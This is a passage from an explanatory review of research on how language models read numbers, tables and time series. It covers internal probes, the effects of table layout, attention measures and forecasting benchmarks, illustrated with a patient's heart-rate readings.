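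Some of the wrong answers depended more on the order of the numbers than on their values. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always gave the second number. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama-2 switched to the other position, so it was copying the answer's position from the example. Every model improved when given up to five examples in which the right answer alternated between first and second place. Even then, the small models were close to guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 7%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini got 75 to 85% of those pairs right.

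The probes had learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while the models had seen only one. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a particular task, closed most of the gap in accuracy. Training on the same 8,000 questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, compared with 96.4% for the probes. So the models mainly lacked practice at this kind of question. It is hard to say whether they learned to report a comparison they were already making or to make a better one, because fine-tuning also changes the hidden states.

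To test whether better internal representations cause better answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models again with a second term in the training objective:

total error = error in the written answer + 0.02 × error of the probe

The second term trains the model to represent the comparison more clearly. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1 got about ten more of the 1,600 questions wrong. This is some evidence of causation, but the extra term also trains the model a second time on the same correct answers, which might help in other ways. Yuchi and colleagues didn't try the more direct test of changing the hidden state while the model is answering.

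### A model that always says yes

A model can register evidence internally even when its answer never changes. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe of the model's internal state still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen valid case would score higher than a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

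The margin, which is the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no", separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without any probe. It tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but the model always answered "yes" because the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold for switching to "no". Subtracting one fixed number from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by moving the margins back to around the threshold.

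So most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin's AUC was 0.980 and the probe's was 0.989, so the probe added very little. Probes don't always find hidden knowledge, either. The probe's AUC was only 0.58 when the task was to follow an ant through four to six moves on a grid, which the smallest model couldn't do.

These were logic puzzles, but the same thing could happen with the heart rates. A model might answer "stable" for every patient and still give "will deteriorate" a higher probability when the heart rate climbs.

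Using letters as answer options can cause a different error. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement. Its answers were almost perfectly reversed because the model had told valid from invalid but attached the verdicts to the wrong letters. Carletti and colleagues also used A and B in their conflict test, so part of the instability they found could come from the letters rather than a shifting preference between figures and text.

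### Counts that don't reach the output

Several studies have looked for the point where a model loses a correct count. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) attributes the loss to the weights of the output step. In the model it examined, the direction in which hidden states change as the count rises is almost at right angles to the output weights for the digits, so a higher count hardly changes any digit's score. When Qwen3-8B could answer only with a digit, adjusting nine sets of those weights brought its accuracy to between 61% and 100%, depending on the task. The tasks included counting, addition and list length.

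*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) puts the fault slightly earlier. In small Llama and Qwen models, a component 85 to 93% of the way through the network overwrites the correct count with a wrong one. Removing it from Llama-3.2-1B only led to different wrong answers, so it wasn't the sole cause. In *RepProbe*, the video model Qwen3-VL tended to answer "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 "eighteen", whatever the true count. Models also gave common number words somewhat more often than rare ones.

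The count a probe can read from a model's hidden state is not necessarily the one the model uses to answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters count long rows of identical items. A linear probe could read the count at every depth they examined. But when they edited the hidden state at the final token so that the probe would read a different count, the model's answer almost never changed, even for rows short enough that the model normally counted correctly. Replacing the entire last-layer state with one from another prompt did carry over the start of that prompt's answer, so the answer was in that state but not in the part the probe was reading.

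In three of the six models, the count did affect the answer elsewhere in the network. Raising it by one at every item's position, from the middle layers on, raised the answer by 0.2 to 0.5. The other three models didn't respond to the change. Experiments that change a model's internal state, like this one and Liu and Liu's with the company filings, are therefore much better evidence that a model uses a number than probes are. Counting is also a harder case than a written number, because the model can look up a heart rate of 118 in the context, but no token there gives the total of a count.

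### Probes on a network that has learned nothing

The gap looks even larger for time series. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on series from six datasets, including muscle recordings, underwater sound and the power use of computers. The models had to classify each series, for example as coming from a healthy muscle or from one with either of two diseases. They saw each series both as a plot and as digits separated by spaces. The researchers scored the answers by F1, averaged over classes. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's picks that were right with the share of the class's cases that it found. A perfect score is 1.

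The models' own answers had F1 scores of 0.15 to 0.26, below the 0.30 that random guessing gives. F1 can fall below that level because it penalizes a model that keeps choosing the same class. Linear probes on the same models' hidden states scored 0.61 to 0.67. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the models represent the differences between classes well but that prompting fails to bring this out.

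Their control experiment weakens that conclusion. They trained probes on the hidden states of an untrained copy of the Llama model with random weights.

| Model | Own answer, digits and plot | Probe, digits and plot | Own answer, digits only | Probe, digits only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.150 | 0.611 | 0.132 | 0.547 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.261 | 0.649 | 0.272 | 0.579 |
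| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.242 | 0.672 | 0.259 | 0.633 |
| Random weights | – | 0.583 | – | 0.572 |

A random network can score this well because it still turns different inputs into different hidden states. The probe then learns which differences go with which class from labelled examples (more than 25,000 in two of the datasets). On the muscle recordings, the probe on the random network scored 0.93 and the one on the real Llama scored 1.00, with only 47 recordings in the test.

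With digits and a plot, the probe scored 0.611 on Llama, while Llama's own answers scored 0.150, a gap of 0.461. The probe scored 0.583 on the random network, which is 0.433 above Llama's answers, or 94% of that gap. The same calculation gives 83% for Mistral and 79% for Qwen, but those comparisons are looser because the random network has Llama's design. With digits alone, the probe did slightly worse on Llama than on the random network, about as well on Mistral, and clearly better on Qwen.

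The result is quite different for plots alone. A probe on the random network scored 0.172, no better than always choosing the most common class, while one on the trained Llama scored 0.678, so training had evidently given Llama useful representations of plots. But for series written as digits, the relevant case here, the experiment gives little evidence that Llama or Mistral had knowledge that prompting failed to bring out.

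The prompted models also had a harder task than the probes. The main experiment gave them no examples, so they could recognize a diseased muscle's signal only if they had already learned what one looks like. Giving them two examples per class didn't help, but most of the probes got far more.

This criticism applies less to the comparison of 570 and 580. Yuchi and colleagues didn't run a random-weight control, but their probes did poorly in the first few layers and exceeded 95% in the higher ones. In the random network, by contrast, scores levelled off from the first layer. Improvement with depth suggests that the model is computing something, and Villuri and colleagues saw the same improvement on their logic puzzles.

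### Attention per token

Another way to look for neglected data is to measure how much attention it receives. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, did this for models that take in images, video, audio, graphs or time series alongside text. Their Modality Dominance Index (MDI) compares the average text token with the average token of the other kind:

MDI = (attention to text ÷ number of text tokens) ÷ (attention to other input ÷ number of other tokens)

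If 100 text tokens receive 60% of the attention and 400 time-series tokens receive 40%, each text token gets 0.6% on average and each time-series token gets 0.1%. The index is the ratio of these two averages, which is 6 here. A value above 1 means text gets more attention per token than the time series.

ChatTS-14B, which receives a series through a separate encoder, had an index of 3.52 in its last two layers. The index rose to 16.25 when the researchers repeated the series tokens ten times, which added no information. They call this attention dilution and suggest that long, repetitive input spreads attention thinly, which favours the more compact text. GraphGPT-7B, which takes networks of linked items as input, was the exception, with an index of 0.20, meaning that each graph token got five times as much attention as a text token. Its index rose to 1.35 after tenfold repetition.

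The rise in ChatTS's index doesn't mean that the series as a whole lost attention. Wu and colleagues also report text's share of attention relative to its share of tokens, which implies that the series received about 8% of the attention before the repetition and 12% after. If each copy had attracted as much attention as the original, that share could have grown to as much as 45%. The extra copies received little extra attention, which is reasonable because they contained nothing new. The index would rise tenfold even in a model that gave the series the same total attention as before.

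The graph model shows the reverse. Its index suggests that it favours the graph, but 86% of its attention went to the text, because the text had about 597 tokens and the graph had 25.

Wu and colleagues say that the index doesn't measure causal importance, and their image experiments support this. When they removed all but the most informative 10% of image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, its index fell from 15.63 to 3.46, but its accuracy barely changed, from 33.2% to 33.7%. Removing tokens at random lowered the index just as much and reduced accuracy to 30.3%. In a separate analysis, they sorted questions by the index and removed the images. Accuracy dropped most on the questions with the highest index, from 30% to 10%. They take this to mean that the model attends least to images on the questions that most depend on them. But the drop also shows that the model had been using those images, despite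 the low attention per token.

The index is also of little use for studying ordinary prompts. ChatTS's series tokens come from its encoder, but heart rates pasted into a prompt as digits become text tokens, so the index would count them as text, along with the nurse's note.

### What the training rewards

A model might also learn to neglect a series during training. *TimeSense* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens when training checks only the text of the model's answers. Training reduces the model's errors on each token of the correct answer, but most of those tokens are ordinary words, many of which the model can predict from the question and the surrounding sentence. In the paper's example, words contributed far more to the total error than the numbers that depended on the series. While producing those numbers, the model attended mainly to the written instructions.

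Their remedy is to make the model reproduce the series as well. A small extra network tries to rebuild the original values from the hidden states at the series tokens, and the training objective becomes

total error = error in the text + error in the rebuilt series

The second term covers both the values and their frequencies, so the model also has to preserve quick fluctuations. If the hidden states lose details of the series, this error grows even when the text is perfect.

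Removing the extra network lowered TimeSense-14B's score on comparing successive trends from 0.84 to 0.39, and on detecting anomalies from 0.82 to 0.51. This fits the argument, but an additional training task might improve a model's use of a series even if the model hadn't been neglecting it. Removing a different part, which gives the model the position of each value, lowered the score on successive trends further, to 0.15. Without the extra network, the model still identified the overall trend 97 to 99% of the time, so training on text answers alone hadn't taught it to ignore the series altogether.

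## How do a table's layout and the question asked affect accuracy?

The question usually affects accuracy more than the layout does. When researchers gave models the same tables as CSV, Markdown or HTML, average accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Models made many more errors on questions that involved averages, totals or several conditions than on questions that only required looking up a single value. But layout can matter for a particular model, and it changes how many tokens a table takes up.

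### One table in four layouts

Suppose the patient's monitor also records breaths per minute. The last three hours of readings are shortest as CSV, which puts each row on its own line and a comma between entries:

```
time,heart rate,breaths
12:00,101,18
13:00,109,20
14:00,118,24
```

Markdown, a simple way of formatting text that is common on sites such as GitHub, uses vertical bars and a line under the column names:

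```
| time | heart rate | breaths |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 101 | 18 |
| 13:00 | 109 | 20 |
| 14:00 | 118 | 24 |
```

JSON repeats the column names in every row:

```
[{"time": "12:00", "heart rate": 101, "breaths": 18},
{"time": "13:00", "heart rate": 109, "breaths": 20},
{"time": "14:00", "heart rate": 118, "breaths": 24}]
```

HTML, the language of web pages, puts a pair of tags around every cell and every row:

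```
<table>
<tr><th>time</th><th>heart rate</th><th>breaths</th></tr>
<tr><td>12:00</td><td>101</td><td>18</td></tr>
<tr><td>13:00</td><td>109</td><td>20</td></tr>
<tr><td>14:00</td><td>118</td><td>24</td></tr>
</table>
```

| Layout | Characters, without line breaks | Column names appear | Entries between "heart rate" and 118 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSV | 59 | once | 8 |
| Markdown | 104 | once | 8 |
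| JSON | 157 | in every row | 0 |
| HTML | 210 | once | 8 |

A model reading the CSV version has to connect 118 with a column name nine entries earlier to tell that it is a heart rate. In a table with *c* columns, an entry in row *r* comes *c* × *r* entries after its column name. In row 50 of a 20-column table, that is 1,000 entries. JSON avoids the problem by putting the name directly before each value.

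Some layouts can also express structures that others can't. For example, the heading "heart rate" might cover two columns, "lowest" and "highest". HTML can mark the heading as two columns wide, but CSV and ordinary Markdown can't, so the writer has to repeat the heading or leave a cell blank.

### The same data in different layouts

In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) compared six layouts, including one of their own, also called LTEM. It is Markdown with a few extra marks, such as "<<" for a cell merged with the one to its left. A program set the structure of 1,089 artificial tables, and language models filled them in and wrote four questions about each. Five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the questions with the tables in each layout. The researchers also asked one question about each of 515 real tables from HiTab, an older collection with many multi-level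 headings.

| Layout | Average tokens per artificial table | Exact answers, artificial tables | Exact answers, real tables | Right number, real tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTEM | 228 | 81.3% | 28.9% | 50.4% |
| HTML | 392 | 81.2% | 29.5% | 51.9% |
| Markdown | 217 | 81.0% | 28.5% | 51.5% |
| CSV | 149 | 80.8% | 26.6% | 51.5% |
| LaTeX | 227 | 77.7% | 29.2% | 52.7% |

The sixth layout, a Markdown variant called MultiMarkdown, did about as well as ordinary Markdown. On the artificial tables, all the layouts except LaTeX, a typesetting system for scientific papers, scored within half a point of each other. HTML used 2.6 times as many tokens as CSV for practically the same accuracy.

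LaTeX's low score came mostly from one model. Based on the paper's counts of right and wrong answers, Qwen3-235B scored about 15 points lower with LaTeX than with LTEM, while the other four models scored 0.7 points lower on average. LaTeX also led to many more answers that the scoring program couldn't process, so some errors probably came from how the models formatted their answers rather than how they read the table.

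On the real tables, LaTeX rose from last place to second and CSV fell to last. CSV can't represent merged headings, which could explain its lower score if the models needed them. It's hard to conclude that the models understood the CSV tables less well, though, because CSV scored about the same as HTML when the researchers checked only whether the number was right.

On the artificial tables, the gap between Markdown and LTEM also stayed small when tables had merged cells or multi-level headings. With Markdown, exact answers fell from 86% on plain grids to 79% on tables with merged cells and 74% on those with multi-level headings. LTEM, which marks these structures explicitly, was less than one percentage point better at every level. The harder tables were also larger, which could explain part of the decline.

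The artificial tables may understate the effect of layout, however. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if two small models gave the same answer as GPT-5-mini, which wrote the question. This removed questions that small models find hard, and layout might matter most for those.

### Tables from mobile-phone standards

*TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) used more difficult tables, taken from the technical standards for mobile networks. Over a quarter of its tables have multi-level headings, and many have footnotes that change what a value means. Experts checked 500 multiple-choice questions with five options each. Each model answered every question 16 times, and the researchers scored its most frequent answer.

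The models needed the tables to answer, since no general-purpose model got more than 41% right without them. Given the tables, seven open-weight models averaged 81.7% with HTML, 80.8% with Markdown and 80.7% with JSON. Qwen3-32B did best, with 92.0% for HTML and 90.4% for both Markdown and JSON, a difference of eight questions.

Ezzakri and colleagues say HTML led because it marks structure explicitly. But they extracted the tables as HTML and then converted them to JSON and Markdown, and any structure lost in the conversion could also explain the lead. The two Llama models did slightly better with Markdown than with HTML.

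Some models scored higher when given the same table in two layouts. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 57.4% with Markdown to 62.6% with Markdown and JSON together. The JSON copy added no data, so the model must have been missing something in the Markdown version alone. The best models gained a point or less from extra copies.

### Does JSON make lookup easier?

JSON repeats the column name beside each value, which should help a model look things up. *TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence for this from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. JSON did better than LaTeX and Markdown on questions that asked "who" or for a sum, but worse on questions that asked "which" or about order. The paper's explanation is that the repeated names make each row easier to understand but use up attention needed to compare rows.

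The explanation only partly fits, because adding up a column also requires several rows. The evidence is also limited. Overall accuracy was 72.2% for JSON, 71.2% for Markdown and 70.7% for LaTeX. Judging by the reported error margins, there were about 200 questions, so JSON led LaTeX by about three questions, and each of the nine question types had few examples. Kim and colleagues found no such pattern between CSV, Markdown and HTML, but they didn't test JSON.

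Kwok and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a 2026 model that newer ones have since replaced. The model worked in steps, using tools to filter or sort the table and receiving the result in a fixed layout. In a second version, it also had to predict basic features of the next table, such as its columns, and could combine simple steps.

| Questions | JSON | LaTeX | Markdown | Image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
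| WikiTableQuestions | 87.4% | 86.4% | 87.9% | 85.9% |
| MMQA (several linked tables) | 69.5% | 70.1% | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| MMTU (lookup, questions and fact-checking) | 46.5% | 46.5% | 64.7% | 60.6% |
| MMTU, with prediction | 70.7% | 65.7% | 67.7% | 76.8% |

Layout made almost no difference on the first two sets. On MMTU, GPT-5.4 scored 18 points higher with Markdown than with JSON, which is too much to be chance. But with prediction, its JSON score rose by 24 points and passed Markdown. GPT-5.4 could evidently read most of those JSON tables, and something else about the procedure had been causing errors.

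The model did best when it could choose between text and an image at each step. With prediction added, it reached 92.4% on WikiTableQuestions, 78.7% on MMQA and 81.8% on MMTU. For comparison, Kwok and colleagues cite a score of about 69% for GPT-5 on the full MMTU benchmark, which has around 28,000 questions and covers a wider range of tasks.

Showing models tables as images raised accuracy in one test and lowered it in another. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 81.8% of WikiTableQuestions correctly from images, about 10 points more than from text. In *TeleTables*, Gemma-27B scored 81.0% with HTML and 53.8% with images. The standards tables in *TeleTables* are more complicated, which may make them harder to read as images. The prompt that Kwok and colleagues published also includes the first 15 rows as JSON at every step, regardless of the rest of the table's layout. If they used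 this prompt in every condition, the models given images could read many of the values as text, and the differences between layouts are less informative.

A bigger change in format had a clearer effect in ClinicNumRobBench, the set of vital-sign questions by Nguyen and colleagues. GPT-5 compared and counted values much less accurately in clinical notes than in a JSON-like layout. So whether the data is structured at all seems to matter more than which structured layout it uses.

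### The same table with different questions

Kim and colleagues asked four kinds of question about every artificial table, so differences in accuracy between the kinds can't be due to the tables. Ezzakri and colleagues also sorted their questions by type, but they may have asked different types about different tables.

| Question | Five models, artificial tables in HTML | Qwen3-32B, standards tables |
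| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up one value | 83.8% | 94.7% |
| Count items | 92.5% | 92.4% |
| Simple arithmetic | – | 93.3% |
| Compare values | 95.4% | 86.6% |
| Total or average several values | 53.1% | 81.7% |
| Apply several conditions at once | – | 62.5% |

Totals and averages were hard in both studies, but the 53.1% figure exaggerates the problem because it counts only exact answers. A model that writes 17.33 where the official answer is 17.3 would get no credit. When only the number had to be right, within a tolerance, the five models scored 94.5% on the HTML tables. A quarter of all the questions asked for a total or average. Even if all the remaining errors were on those questions, the models gave the right number for at least 78% of them.

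Some official answers may also be wrong. Two small models had already reproduced every official answer, so it is unlikely that nearly half of the totals and averages were too difficult for models like GPT-5. Strict scoring probably also explains why looking up a value appears harder than comparing several. A lookup answer can be a phrase or a value with a unit, which a model can easily write slightly differently from the official answer.

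The 62.5% for questions with several conditions is harder to dismiss, because notation errors can't occur in multiple-choice answers. An equivalent question about the patient would be "What was the first hour in which the heart rate was above 100 and the breathing rate was above 20?" The model has to check two columns in every row, remember which rows meet both conditions, and choose the earliest, and a mistake at any step can change the answer.

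Larger tables also caused more errors. Qwen3-32B answered every question correctly on tables with up to five rows and four columns, and 88% on those with more than 20 rows or eight columns. Its accuracy also fell as tables took up more tokens in HTML, from 100% below 500 tokens to about 80% for the most complex tables. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 27%, compared with 20% for guessing.

These tables are small compared with many real ones. The HTML versions of the standards tables averaged 1,224 tokens, and the largest group of artificial tables averaged about 16 rows. A hospital monitor that records one row a minute produces 1,440 rows a day. None of these experiments shows how accuracy changes at that size or tests the strongest models of late 2026.

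### Three wrong answers to one question

Different faults can produce the same low score, as one question from *TeleTables* shows. The table matches index numbers to settings for a phone's transmissions. Under the relevant heading, indices 424 to 703 mean four parallel data streams, and 704 to 1024 are reserved. The table prints only the first and last row of each range, with dots between them. The question asks which of 117, 1022, 513, 10 and 423 means four streams. The answer is 513, which falls in the omitted rows between 424 and 703.

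- Qwen2.5-7B took the reserved range, 704 to 1024, for the one with four streams. This is a misreading.
- Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly stated that 424 to 703 meant four streams. It then wrote that 513 was outside this range and chose 1022, which it had just described as reserved. It had read the limits correctly but got the comparison wrong, which is a miscalculation.
- STaR-8B, a model trained specially for tables, found that 424 meant four streams but didn't recognize that the dots stood for the indices up to 703. It chose 423 as the closest option.

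Qwen3-32B identified the range, checked each option against it and answered correctly.

In one example, Kwok and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to sort a table of names and counts by count and write out the result. The model put the names in the right order but wrote 1 beside every name, including P. Norris, who came first with the highest count, 3. It had apparently used the counts to sort the rows and then failed to copy them.

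These questions have definite answers and don't ask for a judgement, so none of the errors is underweighting. The benchmarks also didn't compare tables with sentences containing the same information.

A table's layout could still affect how much weight a model gives the data. Researchers could test this by measuring how much the data influences the model's decisions, as Liu and Liu did for company filings. Suppose a model answered factual questions equally well from CSV and JSON, but a patient's readings raised its risk estimate by 4 points when presented as CSV and by 12 when presented as JSON. The layout would then be changing how much weight the model gave the readings.

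### How a model finds a cell

In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined how 16 models distribute attention when answering questions about tables. Using 2,000 questions, they measured how widely each layer's attention was spread over the table.

In the early layers, attention covers most of the table. In the middle layers, it narrows to a few cells. When asked which nation had won the most gold medals, Llama-3.1-8B focused on the cell "China", the answer, and the column heading "Gold". Attention spreads out somewhat in the last layers.

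To test whether the models depended on this attention, the researchers blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Across five models, blocking the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking the last quarter made little difference in the Llama-based models. TAMA, a version of Llama trained on tables, lost 58.8 points when the first quarter was blocked but only 6.5 when the last was, presumably because it had already copied what it needed into the hidden states of other tokens. The Qwen models did badly whichever quarter was blocked.

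This experiment shows in which layers the models need the table, but not whether narrowing attention to the right cells produces the answer, because it blocked attention to relevant and irrelevant cells alike.

The table received a fairly small share of the attention overall, less than the general instructions at the start of the prompt. Yet the instructions contributed little to the hidden states from which the models produced their answers, while the table contributed substantially, and more so in the later layers. This is further evidence against using attention shares to measure how much a model relies on the data in its prompt.

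HTML spread the models' attention more widely than Markdown did, perhaps because it has more tags. But accuracy hardly changed. When five models answered directly, the difference in accuracy between the two layouts was at most one point for four of them and two points for the fifth. The hidden states for the two layouts became more alike in deeper layers, which may be why the choice of layout often matters little.

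The models sometimes answered wrongly even when they attended to the right cell. For each of 200 lookup questions, Wang and colleagues listed the 20 cells each model attended to most in layers 10 to 15. When the correct cell was among them, Llama-3.1-8B answered 65.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.2%. The correct cell was on the list for about half of Llama's errors and a quarter of Qwen's. Some of these errors may still be failures to find the cell, because 20 cells can be most of a small table and the model may have attended more strongly to a wrong one.

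## How well do models read a time series written as digits?

Language models read the overall shape of a series better than its details, and most of them forecast worse than small models built for forecasting. They often do better with a plot than with digits when the series is long, although training can reverse this. Models that forecast from both a series and a text can neglect either one, and the best-documented cases are of models that ignore the text.

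### From heart rates to a string of digits

If someone writes a series out as text, predicting its next value becomes a matter of predicting the next tokens. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, worked out a recipe for this. Applied to the patient's heart rates of 88, 94, 101, 109 and 118, it goes as follows:

1. Divide every value by a chosen percentile of the series. The 75th percentile is 109, so the rates become 0.807, 0.862, 0.927, 1 and 1.083.
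2. Round to a fixed precision, here two decimals: 0.81, 0.86, 0.93, 1.00, 1.08.
3. Drop the decimal points, which a fixed precision makes redundant: 81, 86, 93, 100, 108.
4. Put commas between the values and, for GPT-3, spaces between the digits: 8 1 , 8 6 , 9 3 , 1 0 0 , 1 0 8.

The model then continues the string. If it writes "1 1 7", the forecast is 1.17 × 109, or about 128 beats per minute. In practice, one draws perhaps 20 continuations and takes the median at each step. Dividing by a percentile below the maximum gives some values an extra digit, so the model has examples of how to write larger numbers. Rounding can hide a change of half a beat per minute, because a hundredth is worth 1.09 beats per minute here.

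Putting spaces between digits keeps GPT-3's tokenizer from splitting numbers irregularly. The spaces improved GPT-3's forecasts on a series of Australian wine data but made LLaMA-2's worse, because LLaMA-2's tokenizer already separated the digits.

The recipe turns five readings into 16 tokens, none of which contains the trend. The first digits of the five values are 8, 8, 9, 1 and 1, which looks like a fall unless the model also accounts for how many digits follow. The model has to assemble each value from its tokens before it can compare the values. Hundreds of readings mean many such comparisons and a long input. *KairosVL* (Si, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o used five to eight tokens per value in tests. At that rate, a day of readings taken every 30 seconds fills between 14,400 and 23,040 tokens.

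### The dispute over forecasting

Gruver and colleagues tested GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 70B on three benchmark collections containing 29 datasets in total. Their method came first or second in average error on each collection, without training on those series. They attributed this to the models' preference for simple and repetitive patterns, which suits data with seasonal cycles. GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3, which they blamed on how it splits numbers into tokens and on its poorly calibrated uncertainty.

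In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three popular forecasters built around GPT-2 or LLaMA and either removed the language model or replaced it with a small new layer. For each forecaster, they compared the stripped-down versions with the full one on 13 datasets, using two measures of error. A stripped-down version had lower error than the full one in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

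These counts slightly overstate the case against the full forecasters, because each competed against three stripped-down versions. If all four were equally good, the full one would win six or seven times out of 26 by chance. OneFitsAll won seven times, CALF four times and Time-LLM never. So the language model seems to have added nothing to OneFitsAll, and Time-LLM did better when it was stripped down.

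But in these forecasters, a small network turns pieces of the series into vectors and passes those to the language model instead of digits. The result therefore doesn't contradict Gruver and colleagues, whose models received the series as text.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, replied that the earlier tests were too small. They trained forecasters on 55 datasets and compared three versions: one with GPT-2's pretrained weights, one with random weights, and one without GPT-2. When they kept GPT-2 frozen, the pretrained version had the lowest error on six of ten datasets seen in training and six of seven that were not. This is decent evidence that pretraining on text helps with unfamiliar series. The comparison with random weights is weaker evidence, because the frozen random version did worse than the version without GPT-2 on all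 17 datasets. This study also used vectors instead of digits. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls the evidence mixed and notes that a fair test must keep everything except the language model the same, including the encoder and the tuning effort.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, argue that a small amount of noise can make prompted models fail. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025), however, reports that adding a little noise to one dataset before prompting improved the forecasts of nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at most of the noise levels tried. Both findings suggest that prompted forecasts are sensitive to changes that hardly alter the series.

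### Forecasts in 2026

More recent models still forecast less accurately than the specialists. In *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 96 past values of a series, along with relevant text, and asked for the next 12. All the forecast periods began after 30 January 2025, to reduce the chance that a model had already learned the outcome. The table shows the errors of seven of these models and one specialist, relative to the error of a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the last cycle. A value of 1 means the model did no better than the seasonal naive forecast.

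| Model | Absolute error | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM-2.5 (specialist, numbers only) | 0.788 | 0.729 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.812 | 3.101 |
| GPT-5 | 0.843 | 1.299 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.917 | 8.890 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.930 | 2.762 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.947 | 1.122 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.022 | 10.014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.261 | 13.445 |

All eight language models had larger errors than TimesFM-2.5, which received none of the text. Five of them had lower absolute error than the naive forecast, but all eight had higher squared error, which gives much more weight to large misses. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts were evidently reasonable most of the time and occasionally wildly wrong. Nearly a quarter of the language models' answers also contained too few values.

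Prompted models did far worse on MUSE, a benchmark of 14 datasets, in results published in *Pythia*, by Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026). Qwen3.6-27B had 8.5 times the error of the naive forecast and Gemma-4-26B had 10 times, while predicting zero at every step gave 4.6 times. A model that can read the digits should beat a constant zero, so the cause is probably more basic, such as the scale or format of the answers. Qwen3-VL-32B, an older model of similar size, did slightly better than the naive forecast in the other test. The data differed, but a gap this wide suggests that the prompting procedure matters a great deal.

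### The whole series and a single moment

Forecasting a series is harder than describing it, since the future may not follow from the past. In *From Recognition to Understanding*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about sets of three to six related series, each several hundred steps long. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 71% of questions about trends, cycles or local patterns, and 57% of questions about how the series would continue. Qwen2.5-32B, which read the series as digits, scored 43% and 35% on the same questions. Guessing would give 22 to 24%. On a second set of questions, GPT-5.1's gap was smaller, 69% against 64%.

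A model can misread several values and still notice that a series rises, but to find one odd reading, such as a spike at 14:07, it must read that value and its time correctly. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MMTS-BENCH*, tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2,424 questions and found them weaker on local questions than on global ones. The models did substantially better when they reasoned before answering.

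Scores on such benchmarks can overstate how well models read a series. When Yin and colleagues had a language model write questions in a single step, a model could answer about 57% of them without seeing the series, compared with 37.5% from guessing, because the wording revealed the answers. A more careful procedure reduced this to 44%, and expert review to 35%.

Models find it even harder to recognize what kind of process produced a series. On TimerBed, a collection of six classification tasks, GPT-5.1 averaged 40%, where guessing gives 33%. On heart recordings it scored 27%, where guessing gives 25%. But it had no labelled examples to learn from, and neither did the prompted models that Schumacher and colleagues tested.

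### Digits or a plot

Many models also accept images, so a line chart of the series can replace the digits. Si and colleagues compared the two formats on about 100 real cases from web service monitoring. Each case came with written rules for handling alerts, such as when to raise their priority, and the model chose between two actions.

| Model | Input | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
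| GPT-4o | digits | 33.3% | 41.6% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | plot | 83.3% | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | digits | 72.6% | 42.5% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | plot | 79.4% | 62.5% | 48.7% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | digits | 38.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | plot | 66.7% | 70.0% | 49.3% |

Models scored higher with the plot than with digits every time, often by a wide margin. A model that couldn't understand the data could get 50% by guessing, but GPT-4o got only 17.8% from digits in the third scenario, which had the longest series. Si and colleagues explain that the models often copied out large amounts of data while reasoning, sometimes until they hit the limit on answer length, and that GLM-4V-Plus produced irrelevant text. So the gap measures failures to finish an answer as well as failures to read the data. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first scenario, the plot's advantage was only about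 7 points.

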